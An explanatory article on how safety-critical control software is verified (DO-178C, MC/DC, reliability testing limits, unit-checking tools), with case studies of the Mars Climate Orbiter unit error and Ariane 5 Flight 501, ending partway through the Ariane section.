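# Verifying safety-critical control software before deployment

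## What it means to verify control software before it is used

Control software is the program inside a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for engines, brakes, valves or steering surfaces. Aircraft, spacecraft and modern cars depend on it, and an error can wreck the vehicle or kill people. Engineers therefore verify it before use by reviewing it, testing it, sometimes proving mathematical statements about it, and asking outsiders to check it again. Civil aviation has had written guidance for this work since 1982, and most of the vocabulary also applies to other vehicles.

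### The control loop

One example of control software is an autopilot that holds an aircraft at 10,000 feet. A sensor measures the outside air pressure, and the software uses that reading and the ones just before it to estimate the altitude and how fast it is changing. If the estimate is 40 feet too low, the software sends a command to raise the nose slightly. An actuator, here a motor that moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail), carries out the command. The aircraft climbs, the outside pressure drops, and the sensor measures the new pressure. This cycle, called the control loop, repeats many times a second.

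Each output in a control loop affects the next input, so a mistake can grow with every cycle. If the decision step has a wrong sign, the software lowers the nose of an aircraft that is already too low, the next reading shows a larger error, and the next command lowers the nose further. Even if every calculation is correct, a short delay between reading and command can make the aircraft swing above and below its target by increasing amounts.

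Whether such software is safety-critical depends on what happens when it fails. An error in an altitude calculation can be harmless if the result only appears on a seat-back map, but deadly if an autopilot uses it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, describes a safety-critical function in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as one whose failure when the aircraft needs it would be catastrophic. Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane.

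### Right software, right requirements

Verification checks that software meets its written requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are right for the real task. For example, an autopilot required to hold a constant height above sea level passes verification if it does so. But if the aircraft's job is to survey rising ground from a constant height above that ground, the requirement is wrong, and an autopilot that meets it will fly the aircraft into a hillside.

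*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study of the reasoning behind aviation's main software standard, makes the same point more formally. Software can satisfy all its detailed requirements and still fail at its intended function if those requirements do not accurately reflect what the whole system needs. More tests against the same requirements will not reveal the problem, because the tests contain the same error.

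Different tests find different errors. A unit test runs one small piece of code (the unit) by itself, such as the function that converts air pressure to altitude. It can catch a wrong constant or a missing case, but not a mismatch between two pieces that each work alone. An integration test runs the pieces together and checks what passes between them. It can reveal that the altitude function outputs feet while the decision step treats the number as metres, but it may miss this if testers feed one piece hand-made data instead of connecting it to the other.

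Neither of these tests shows how the aircraft moves. In a closed-loop test, the software's commands change a simulated or real vehicle, and its sensor readings go back to the software, so both the growing swings and the wrong sign become visible. But a simulator is built on its builders' beliefs about the aircraft. If they believe that a positive command turns the elevator up, and on the real aircraft it turns down, no simulated flight will reveal the error. An end-to-end test is the most likely to expose it, because it runs the whole chain from the first input to the last effect with the real parts connected. However, end-to-end tests tend to come late, cost a lot and cover few situations.

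The feet-and-metres error is a disagreement about what a number means, and the paper remedy is an interface specification, the document that fixes what one program passes to another. For the altitude value it would give:

- the format, for instance a 32-bit floating-point number
- the units, feet
- the range, perhaps −1,000 to 50,000, and what the receiver does with a value outside it
- the timing, such as a fresh value every 50 milliseconds, and the age at which the receiver must discard an old one
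- the meaning: height above sea level and not above the ground, with a special value for a dead sensor

Format is the easiest of these to check by machine, and meaning is the hardest, because an altitude of 3,000 feet has the same bits in memory whether it is measured from sea level or from the ground.

### How aviation grades software by harm

According to the FAA guidance, engineers can test every case for a simple system. For complex or highly connected systems, this is either impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system may enter, or impractical, because there are too many. For those systems the guidance recommends "development assurance", which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

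DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011, covers software in detail. A safety assessment of the aircraft first establishes the worst effect that a software malfunction could have. That effect determines which of five levels applies to the software, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability of that failure condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Code that the tests must cover |
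|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ or less | 71 | every statement, every decision, every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about $10^{-7}$ or less | 69 | every statement, every decision |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | about $10^{-5}$ or less | 62 | every statement |
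| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload, some discomfort | about $10^{-3}$ or less | 26 | no code coverage required |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 | no code coverage required |

The probabilities come from the FAA guidance and apply to failures of aircraft systems. DO-178C specifies the work to be done but does not set a failure rate for the program.

At level A, much of that work is tracing. A reviewer must be able to trace any system requirement through more detailed requirements to the lines of code that implement it, and to the tests that check it and their results. The reviewer must also be able to trace any line of code back to a requirement. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that this two-way tracing is meant to ensure that every line of code has a purpose and every requirement is addressed.

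Tests, too, must come from the requirements. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain why in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide to the standard's previous edition, DO-178B. Testers who derive their tests from the code tend to take whatever the code produces as the right answer, and they cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. So the developer first runs the requirements-based tests and then measures their coverage, which is how much of the code they exercised. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

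### One decision, four tests

Level C requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Level B also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

One rule for the altitude hold disconnects the autopilot if the pilot presses a button (A), or if the two altimeters disagree (B) while the landing gear is down (C). This can be written as A or (B and C). The three conditions have eight possible combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

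| Test | A: button pressed | B: altimeters disagree | C: gear down | Autopilot disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | true | yes |
| 2 | false | false | true | no |
| 3 | false | true | false | no |
| 4 | true | true | false | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in B, and their outcomes differ, so B independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for C, and tests 3 and 4 show it for A.

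Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", so that the code computes A or B or C. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, produce both outcomes of the decision and give each condition both values, but the faulty program passes both. Test 2 reveals the error because the autopilot disconnects when the gear is down and the altimeters agree, although it should stay connected.

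In general, a decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests for MC/DC, compared with $2^n$ to test every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of some 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of level A airborne equipment from 1995, more than 16,000 had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

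The criterion is a compromise. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that nobody had found an objective measure of software quality, so the industry relied on coverage to decide when testing was complete. Holloway and Graydon found a related gap when they tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At many steps, they could only assert that meeting a set of objectives was enough, because neither the standard nor its supporting documents gave a reason. The standard may still produce safe software, but the case for it rests more on engineering judgement and experience than on a derivation.

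### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

An alternative to judgement would be to measure how often the software fails. The target at the top level is about one failure in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure as a budget of at most one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

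Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that its faults are there from the start. But the program receives unpredictable inputs, and occasionally one triggers a fault, so failures appear random from the outside.

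Let $p$ be the chance of failure in any one hour, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of running $t$ hours without a failure is

$$(1-p)^t \approx e^{-pt}.$$

Now suppose that a test of $t$ hours shows no failure at all. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the testers need such a clean run to be unlikely, at most a 5% chance, if the rate were really $p$ or worse. So they need

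$$e^{-pt} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p = 10^{-9}$ that is 3 billion hours, so one test rig would have to run without a fault for about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but they note that testing more than ten copies of such equipment is rarely economically feasible.

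They also consider testing faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing is enough. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and its computer usually has little spare capacity to run tests faster.

Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that they reanalyse, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. On the fitted curve, 23 faults would have to go before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. (That this resembles the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

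The most attractive way to avoid an impossibly long test is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the machine follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, then at one run per second two versions will fail together only about once in 100 million hours. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written and ran a million inputs through them. Shared failures were far more common than independence would predict. Programmers seem to tend to make mistakes in the same places. Showing that shared failures are rare enough in a particular set of versions would require the same impossibly long test.

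This argument is limited to extreme reliability targets and assumes that nobody examines the program's code. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. By the same formula, a less extreme target of one failure in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten rigs can complete in about four months. Even then, the result holds only if the test inputs resemble those in service and someone can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

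Butler and Finelli see only two choices for the top level: relax the target or give up on demonstrating it by experiment. Aviation has in effect taken the second, which is why DO-178C consists of objectives for the work. Approval then depends on people weighing evidence, so it matters who they are. Independent assessment is a check by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did. DO-178C requires a milder form of independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, in which the person who verifies a piece of work must be someone other than its author.

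### When nobody wrote the rules

Everything so far assumes that a person wrote down what the software should do in each situation. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. To build the altitude hold this way, engineers might take a neural network, a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and adjust the weights until its commands kept a simulated aircraft level. The code that runs in the aircraft is a routine that multiplies and adds, and engineers cannot trace a requirement such as a 50-foot error limit to any single line or weight.

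A learned system breaks the two-way trace between requirements and code. In a conventional program, requirements lead to a detailed design and the design leads to code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that in a learned system the training process and the weights replace the source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. A network with fixed weights can give the same output for the same input every time, so the paper's claim that neural networks violate the standard's assumption of deterministic behaviour is true of some systems but too broad. A European study quoted in the paper better identifies the problem as the merely statistical link between the requirements and the finished system.

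A developer could meet the code coverage objective for a neural network and learn almost nothing about how it behaves, because nearly every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an earlier finding that one randomly chosen input was enough to reach 100% code coverage of a network. Human review doesn't fill the gap, because nobody can read a table of weights and judge whether it is accurate or consistent with a requirement. Verification therefore relies more on testing large numbers of inputs, where the $3/p$ rule applies to a network just as it does to any other program.

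The scheme still partly works for machine learning, and regulators have begun to work out additional rules. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that recognises runway signs, developed against the objectives for level C, two grades below the level for software whose failure can destroy the aircraft. Of the 23 objectives in the paper's analysis, the developers met 14 directly. They covered another four, on testing the executable code, by testing the network model instead, and justified the remaining five through the design of the system around the network.

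## The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter to a unit error

Mars Climate Orbiter was a NASA weather satellite for Mars that would also relay radio signals for a lander due in December 1999. It left Earth on 11 December 1998 and fell silent on 23 September 1999, four minutes after it began braking into orbit. A program on the ground had written thruster data in pound-force seconds, but the program that read the data treated the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit in the interface specification. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) calls this error the root cause and lists eight contributing causes, most of which help explain why nobody caught it in time.

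### From thruster to trajectory

Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the orbiter and operated it from day to day, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. Lockheed Martin sent the wrong numbers to JPL.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the craft turns in the other. Sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter because its single solar array stuck out on one side, so the wheels had to spin faster and faster to hold it steady. Before a wheel reached its maximum speed, thrusters fired to steady the craft while the wheel slowed down. The project called this angular momentum desaturation (AMD).

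Each firing also gave the whole craft a small push, which the navigators had to include in their calculated path. The information reached them in four steps:

1. The orbiter radioed data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program named SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed the data, using the manufacturer's figures for the performance of the thrusters.
3. SM_FORCES wrote the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, into a file called the AMD file.
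4. JPL's navigation software read the impulse from the file and used it to update the path.

The thruster figures in step 2 were in pounds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so SM_FORCES wrote 1 where the specification called for 4.45, and the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor. (A later case study, NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), states that the error increased the figures, but a force in pounds is a smaller number than the same force in newtons.)

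An invented firing shows the size of the error. Suppose the thrusters deliver an impulse $J$ of 1 pound-force second to the orbiter, whose mass $m$ at launch was 629 kg. The change in speed is

$$\Delta v = \frac{J}{m} = \frac{4.45\ \text{N·s}}{629\ \text{kg}} \approx 0.0071\ \text{m/s}.$$

The navigation software reads the 1 in the file as 1 newton-second and gets

$$\Delta v = \frac{1\ \text{N·s}}{629\ \text{kg}} \approx 0.0016\ \text{m/s}.$$

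The difference is about 5.5 millimetres per second, or 20 metres an hour. If nothing else acted on the craft, it would be 47 km from its calculated position after 100 days.

Mars Climate Orbiter fired its thrusters to remove momentum from its reaction wheels 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had assumed that it resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical solar arrays on which sunlight pressed evenly. The original plan would have reduced the problem by turning Mars Climate Orbiter 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect of sunlight. Engineers later decided that this was unnecessary and dropped it, but the navigators never heard about the decision or its effect on the spacecraft's path.

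### The approach to Mars

On 15 September the orbiter made its last planned course correction, intended to take it 226 km above Mars on its first close approach. Estimates of that altitude then fell as the orbiter neared the planet.

| Time | Altitude of closest approach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 226 km | target of the last correction |
| The week before arrival | 150 to 170 km | navigators' estimates after the correction |
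| About an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km | tracking data that included the strong pull of Mars |
| After the loss | 57 km | reconstruction with the corrected thruster data |

Engineers thought the orbiter could survive at altitudes as low as 80 km. Even the last estimate before the burn was above that limit, although it was less than half the altitude planned two weeks earlier.

Shortly before the burn, the team discussed one more correction that was possible in principle. But nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the sequence already running on board left no time to send and check new commands. The orbiter went behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never reappeared. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went into orbit around the Sun.

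On 27 September the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the speed changes. The unit error was discovered two days later.

### Why nine months of flight did not expose the error

For the first four months, the navigators could not use the AMD files because they had format errors and wrong specifications for the orbiter's orientation. Lockheed Martin e-mailed the navigators when a firing took place, and they estimated its effect themselves. They began using the files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that the data underestimated the effect of the firings.

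The navigators could not easily see how large the error was, because they tracked the craft by the Doppler shift in its radio signal. This change in frequency gives a spacecraft's speed towards or away from Earth, along the line of sight. Motion across that line barely changes the frequency, and most of the thrust from these firings was across it. If the push in the invented example had been at 85 degrees to the line of sight, the measured speed would have changed by 0.6 millimetres per second, where the navigation software predicted 0.14. The sideways part of the push, more than ten times larger, would barely have affected the measurement. In the real firings, the sideways thrust was also perpendicular to the direction of flight, and it brought the orbiter closer to Mars than the navigators calculated.

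The navigators calculated the orbiter's path in three ways: from Doppler data alone, from distance measurements alone, and from both together. The Doppler-only results consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the other two did. This disagreement was another sign of a problem, but nobody resolved it.

Throughout the flight, the orbiter's own computer correctly calculated the speed change from each thruster firing in metric units and sent the result to Earth. The navigators did not know these values were available until long after launch. According to the NASA report, comparing them early on with the tracking data might have exposed the unit error.

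When people noticed discrepancies, they mostly handled them by e-mail. The project had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have kept a problem open until someone explained it, but some team members did not understand its purpose. The navigation group was also running three Mars missions at once, with one navigator and a team lead on this one. Both had joined shortly before launch and had not taken part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software.

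### What the board found missing in verification

The mismatch was an ordinary verification failure. The interface specification defined the format and unit of the AMD file, but neither the developers nor the testers of SM_FORCES used the specification properly.

The board found no sign that anyone had tested SM_FORCES end to end. It also could not establish whether the ground software had gone through independent verification and validation, NASA's outside review for critical software. Checks on the interfaces between ground systems were either unfinished or not rigorous enough. The board attributed these failings partly to training, which had not taught staff to recognise ground software that could endanger the mission or to test it end to end. SM_FORCES may have looked less critical than the onboard software because it ran on the ground, but its output helped to steer the spacecraft.

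JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), published a week after the loss, quotes Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, blaming the checks that should have caught the mistake. The board took a similar view and recommended that the lander project, which had the same two partners, audit all data passing between them against the specifications. It also recommended that the people who would use each ground program sign off on it.

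In a second report, on project management (NASA, 2000), the board added that the Mars programme had accepted large cuts in money and staff compared with earlier projects. The board thought it more important that the project had not been disciplined enough in developing, validating and operating the spacecraft to make up for the risk added by the cuts.

### Dimensions as exponents

A computer can do some of this checking. The oldest method is dimensional analysis, which tests whether an equation makes physical sense before anyone puts numbers into it. The dimensions of a mechanical quantity are built from mass, length and time, and can be written as a list of exponents.

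| Quantity | Unit | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | metre per second | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Force | newton | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Impulse | newton-second | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Impulse | pound-force second | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Addition, subtraction and comparison require matching exponents. In the calculation above, impulse divided by mass gives $(1,1,-1)-(1,0,0)=(0,1,-1)$, the exponents of a speed, as expected.

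Unit checking catches a common kind of programming error. In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) found code in a robot named Romeo that added metres to square metres when calculating the distance to a goal. An ordinary compiler accepts this because it treats both values as plain numbers. Tests can miss it too. *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, the download page of a unit-checking tool, gives an example in which a similar error turns $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ into $\sqrt{x^2+y+y}$. The answer is still correct if a tester happens to choose $y=2$.

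But a dimension check would have passed the orbiter's software. The last two rows of the table have the same exponents because a pound-force second and a newton-second are both units of impulse. To catch the error, a checker must also store the size of the unit. For instance, it could put a factor in front of the exponents, storing the newton-second as $(1;\,1,1,-1)$ and the pound-force second as $(4.45;\,1,1,-1)$. It can then reject a value with the wrong factor or require a conversion.

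### Units in the type system

Programming languages already sort values into types, such as whole numbers and text, and compilers refuse to mix them in certain ways. In the 1990s the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy worked out how to include units in types, and his work led to the units of measure in F#, a language from Microsoft. An F# function for the orbiter's speed change could begin like this:

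```
let speedChange (impulse: float<N*s>) (mass: float<kg>) =
    impulse / mass
```

The compiler works out that the result is in metres per second. If another part of the program passes in a value of type `float<lbf*s>`, the compiler reports an error before the program runs. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives a similar example with Newton's second law. The compiler accepts force minus mass times acceleration but rejects the expression if the programmer uses velocity instead of acceleration.

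Kennedy also proved that if every input to such a program in metres is rescaled to another unit of length, the output changes by exactly the factor that its type predicts, so no program can depend on how long a metre is. As Allen (2026) points out in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, this theorem holds only if the language has no built-in operation for converting units. A conversion from metres to feet depends on how long a metre is. In F#, programmers write conversion factors themselves, as numbers with a unit such as newtons per pound-force. The compiler checks the unit of the factor but cannot detect that someone has typed 0.445 instead of 4.45.

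Allen's paper describes a small language in which adding metres to feet is an error unless the programmer explicitly converts one of them. The language looks up the conversion factor in a list of declarations, and a separate checker tests whether the declarations agree with one another. For example, a list might give a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 metres and, by mistake, a yard as 0.9 metres. Converting yards to metres through feet gives 0.9144, which conflicts with 0.9, so the checker rejects the list. This check depends on redundancy, so it would miss the error if the wrong declaration were the only one linking yards to metres.

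For many programs, the language can also determine whether a wrong declaration could affect the result. An error in the conversion factor for feet has no effect if the program converts to feet and back, because the factor cancels out, but it can change the result of a one-way conversion. Allen proved all of this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The language itself is a research prototype without loops of unlimited length, so nobody could write a complete navigation system in it.

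### Where the type checker stops

Even unit types might not have saved the orbiter, because the two programs exchanged the number through a file and a compiler checks only one program at a time. If both teams had used F#, SM_FORCES would have held the impulse as `float<lbf*s>` but written it to the AMD file as "1.00", without the unit, because F# keeps units only during compilation. The navigation software would have read "1.00" as a plain number, and its programmer would have labeled it `float<N*s>`, as the specification said. Both programs would have compiled without an error, and the navigation software would still have underestimated the impulse by a factor of 4.45.

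One remedy is to put the unit in the file next to the number and have the receiving program convert the number or reject it. This works best if the sending program takes the label from the value's type. If a programmer copies the label from the specification, the file could label a number in pound-force seconds as "newton-seconds", and the receiving program would accept it.

A test with a known answer can reveal a unit error without relying on unit labels. An engineer could take a thruster whose force has been measured on a test stand, choose a firing time that gives 1 pound-force second, and calculate by hand that a 629 kg craft should change speed by 0.0071 m/s. If the data then goes through the real SM_FORCES, the real AMD file and the real navigation software, the result is 0.0016 m/s. The mismatch shows that one of the programs is wrong, though not which one. The test needs the real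 AMD file because a hand-typed one in newton-seconds would have hidden the error.

An independent calculation could also have caught the error during the flight. For every firing, the orbiter's own figure for the speed change should have been about 4.45 times the ground's, and a constant ratio like that strongly suggests a missing unit conversion. A short program could have compared the two sets of figures and raised an alarm when they differed by more than a few per cent. The comparison is only useful if the two calculations are separate. If the orbiter had carried a copy of the ground program, with the same thruster figures in pounds, the results would have matched exactly despite the error.

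### Finding unit errors in existing code

Unit types are easiest to use in a new program, but most control software is already written, often in languages without them. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) notes that many scientific computing libraries still have no built-in unit checking. The main obstacle is labelling existing code with units. In *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification*, Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues (2020) estimate that a weather and climate model with over a million lines of code would need about 100,000 labels.

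CamFort, their tool for Fortran, reduces that work by inferring units. If a programmer labels a distance and a time, and the code divides the distance by the time, the tool can work out the unit of the speed. In a set of small Fortran programs, this removed about 80% of the labelling. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) applies CamFort to a weather forecasting model of over half a million lines. In one file, 28 labels were enough to expose inconsistent units in several instances of an equation. Allen describes how a units checker found an equation in the same model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{6}$.

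In principle, a few labels could also have been enough to find the error in SM_FORCES. If someone had labeled the thruster figures as pounds and the output as newton-seconds, the tool could have inferred the units in the code between them and found the conflict. But someone who knew the figures were in pounds and thought to compare them with the specification could probably have found the error without the tool.

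Ore and colleagues avoided labels altogether by using code that many robots share. Robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS) exchange data in standard messages whose units are documented. The researchers listed the units of 246 message fields in three to four days. Their tool, Phriky-Units, follows those units through each program. When a program adds a quantity with a known unit to one with an unknown unit, the tool treats both as having the same unit. When the program multiplies them, the tool treats the unit of the result as unknown, because the unknown quantity could have any unit.

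Phriky-Units detected inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source robot systems, which together had more than 900,000 lines of code. One navigation program added the square of a force to the square of a torque (a turning force, measured in newton-metres) as part of a distance measure. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) found that Phriky-Units could assign units to only a small fraction of the variables outside the shared message types, so the 11% is not a complete count of faulty systems. Their follow-up tool, Phys, also uses hints from variable names.

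Names can mislead, though. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used drone autopilots in which a variable called "altitude" may hold metres or centimetres. One ArduPilot function predicted how close the drone would come to an obstacle by subtracting the distance to be travelled, in metres, from the current gap, in centimetres, so the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close. Phys would accept this subtraction because both quantities are lengths.

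SA4U stores the size of a unit as a power of ten, so a metre is 0 and a centimetre is −2. Similarly, a newton-second would be 0 and a pound-force second about 0.65, so the orbiter's mismatch would be visible. To find out which unit a variable holds, the tool flies the drone in a simulator and compares the variable with quantities whose units are known. If the variable is always close to 3,000 when the simulated drone is at 30 metres, the variable is probably an altitude in centimetres.

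SA4U also reads the files that define MAVLink, the message format many drones use to communicate with the pilot's computer. These files state the unit of each field in machine-readable form. MAVLink gives distances in metres in more than 450 fields and in centimetres in 35 others. SA4U found 14 new errors in the two autopilots, and 12 of them involved MAVLink messages. Stating units clearly in a message format therefore does not prevent errors if the receiving code ignores them.

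Only two of the 14 were mix-ups between units of the same dimension, like the error on the orbiter. In one, a GPS driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Most of the others concerned the frame of reference, meaning the point and axes from which a measurement is taken. The angle to an obstacle, for example, depends on whether it is measured from the front of the drone or the front of its sensor, so the drone can steer the wrong way even when the numbers and units are right. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) presents a tool that checks ROS programs for frame errors.

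| Study | What the tool compares | Reports that were real errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore and colleagues | dimensions, in ROS programs | 87% of high-confidence reports | 13% |
| *PHYSFRAME* | frames of reference, in ROS programs | 154 of 190 | 19% |
| Taylor and colleagues | units and frames, in drone autopilots | 20 of 32, in five randomly chosen files | 38% |

The false-alarm figures are the share of reports that were wrong. They do not measure how many errors the tools missed, which is harder to establish because the total number of errors is unknown. When Taylor and colleagues tried SA4U on six errors that developers had already found, it detected five, but six is a small sample. A false-alarm rate of 38% may be acceptable when a missed error can crash a drone. SA4U checked ArduPilot's roughly 850,000 lines in 37 minutes, and an engineer can reject a wrong report far more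 quickly than find an error by reading the code.

### Language models as unit checkers

Language models can read comments, variable names and documentation, so they may be able to do the labelling that has kept unit checking from wider use. The security company Trail of Bits released a tool for this in March 2026. According to the company's *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026), the model labels the code with dimensions, and a mechanical check then looks for mismatches. In the company's own test, the tool found 93% of errors from real code audits, compared with 50% when the company simply prompted the model to look for errors. The detection rate is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, since a tool can find more errors by flagging more lines.

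*AI Buckingham* (2026) measured how much a separate check helps. In this system, which searches for scaling laws in physics, a language model assigns dimensions to each quantity, and a checker compares them with reference records. The model may then revise its answer. Among three small OpenAI models, revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 points for GPT-5 mini, the newest, which needed little correction. In one test case, six trials failed because of problems with the checker's corrections and the records it cited, even though all the original dimensions were correct.

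The unit label on the thruster figures has to come from the manufacturer's data. A model given the interface specification could label the output of SM_FORCES as newton-seconds, as the specification requires, and assign the thruster figures a matching unit without evidence. The mechanical check would then miss an error like the orbiter's.

Language models also make unit errors when they write code. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), models wrote programs for a problem from a spacecraft trajectory competition. Inconsistent units and frames of reference were the most critical and widespread source of error. Programs mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. Often a program combined the problem statement's units with the default units of an outside library, such as JPL's tables of planetary positions, without converting between them.

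## Ariane 5 Flight 501 and software reused outside its tested range

On 4 June 1996, a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5, a European rocket for launching satellites, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. A number was too large for the space the program reserved for it. The program came from the older Ariane 4, where it had never caused such a failure. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about 370 million US dollars) and a year's delay. Most of what follows comes from *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the nine-member inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

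### From overflow to break-up

Ariane 5's main computer steered the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles, and to do this it needed data on which way the rocket was pointing. The data came from the inertial reference system (SRI), a box with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran on standby so that the main computer could switch to it if it detected a failure in the active one.

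The board counted time from H0, the start of main engine ignition. Lift-off came about seven seconds later.

| Seconds after H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The SRIs enter flight mode, and their alignment function keeps running |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | A number in the standby SRI exceeds its limit, and the unit shuts down |
| about 0.05 seconds later | The active SRI shuts down for the same reason |
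| next | The main computer swings the booster nozzles, then the main engine nozzle, to their limits |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 | The alignment function would have switched itself off |

The number was the horizontal bias, BH, which indicated the alignment function's precision and rose with the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. BH was too large for this range, so the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction. The program had no code at that point to handle the exception.

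The specification required an SRI to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data line to the main computer, storing the circumstances in memory and stopping its processor. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped, and it read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It therefore made a large correction for a turn that had not happened. The rocket swung more than 20 degrees away from its direction of motion through the air, and the aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage.

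This chain of events is unusually well established for a rocket accident. Searchers recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read how the failure occurred from the units' memories. A simulation using the SRI software and the actual flight trajectory reproduced the failure.

### A function that Ariane 5 did not need

Before launch, an SRI determines which way is down and which way is north by measuring gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still. This alignment takes 45 minutes or more, and on Ariane 4, a hold in the last seconds of the countdown could have forced the launch team to start it again. The designers therefore let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control after a hold. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989.

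Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence from Ariane 4 and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets could share software, and Lions presumed that people thought it unwise to change a program that worked. This reasoning was partly sensible, because any change can introduce errors. But the evidence that the program worked came from Ariane 4 flights and covered only the values those flights had produced, whereas Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

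The alignment function was also meaningless in flight because it assumes the rocket is at rest in a known place. Once the rocket moves, the function treats the movement as sensor error.

### Why three conversions had no protection

A programmer can protect a conversion by checking the number first:

```
if BH > 32767.0 then
    BH_16 := 32767;
elsif BH < -32768.0 then
    BH_16 := -32768;
else
    BH_16 := Integer_16 (BH);
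end if;
```

This code would have converted a BH of 40,000 to 32,767. The value would have been wrong, but the processor would have kept running, and the alignment result served no purpose after lift-off.

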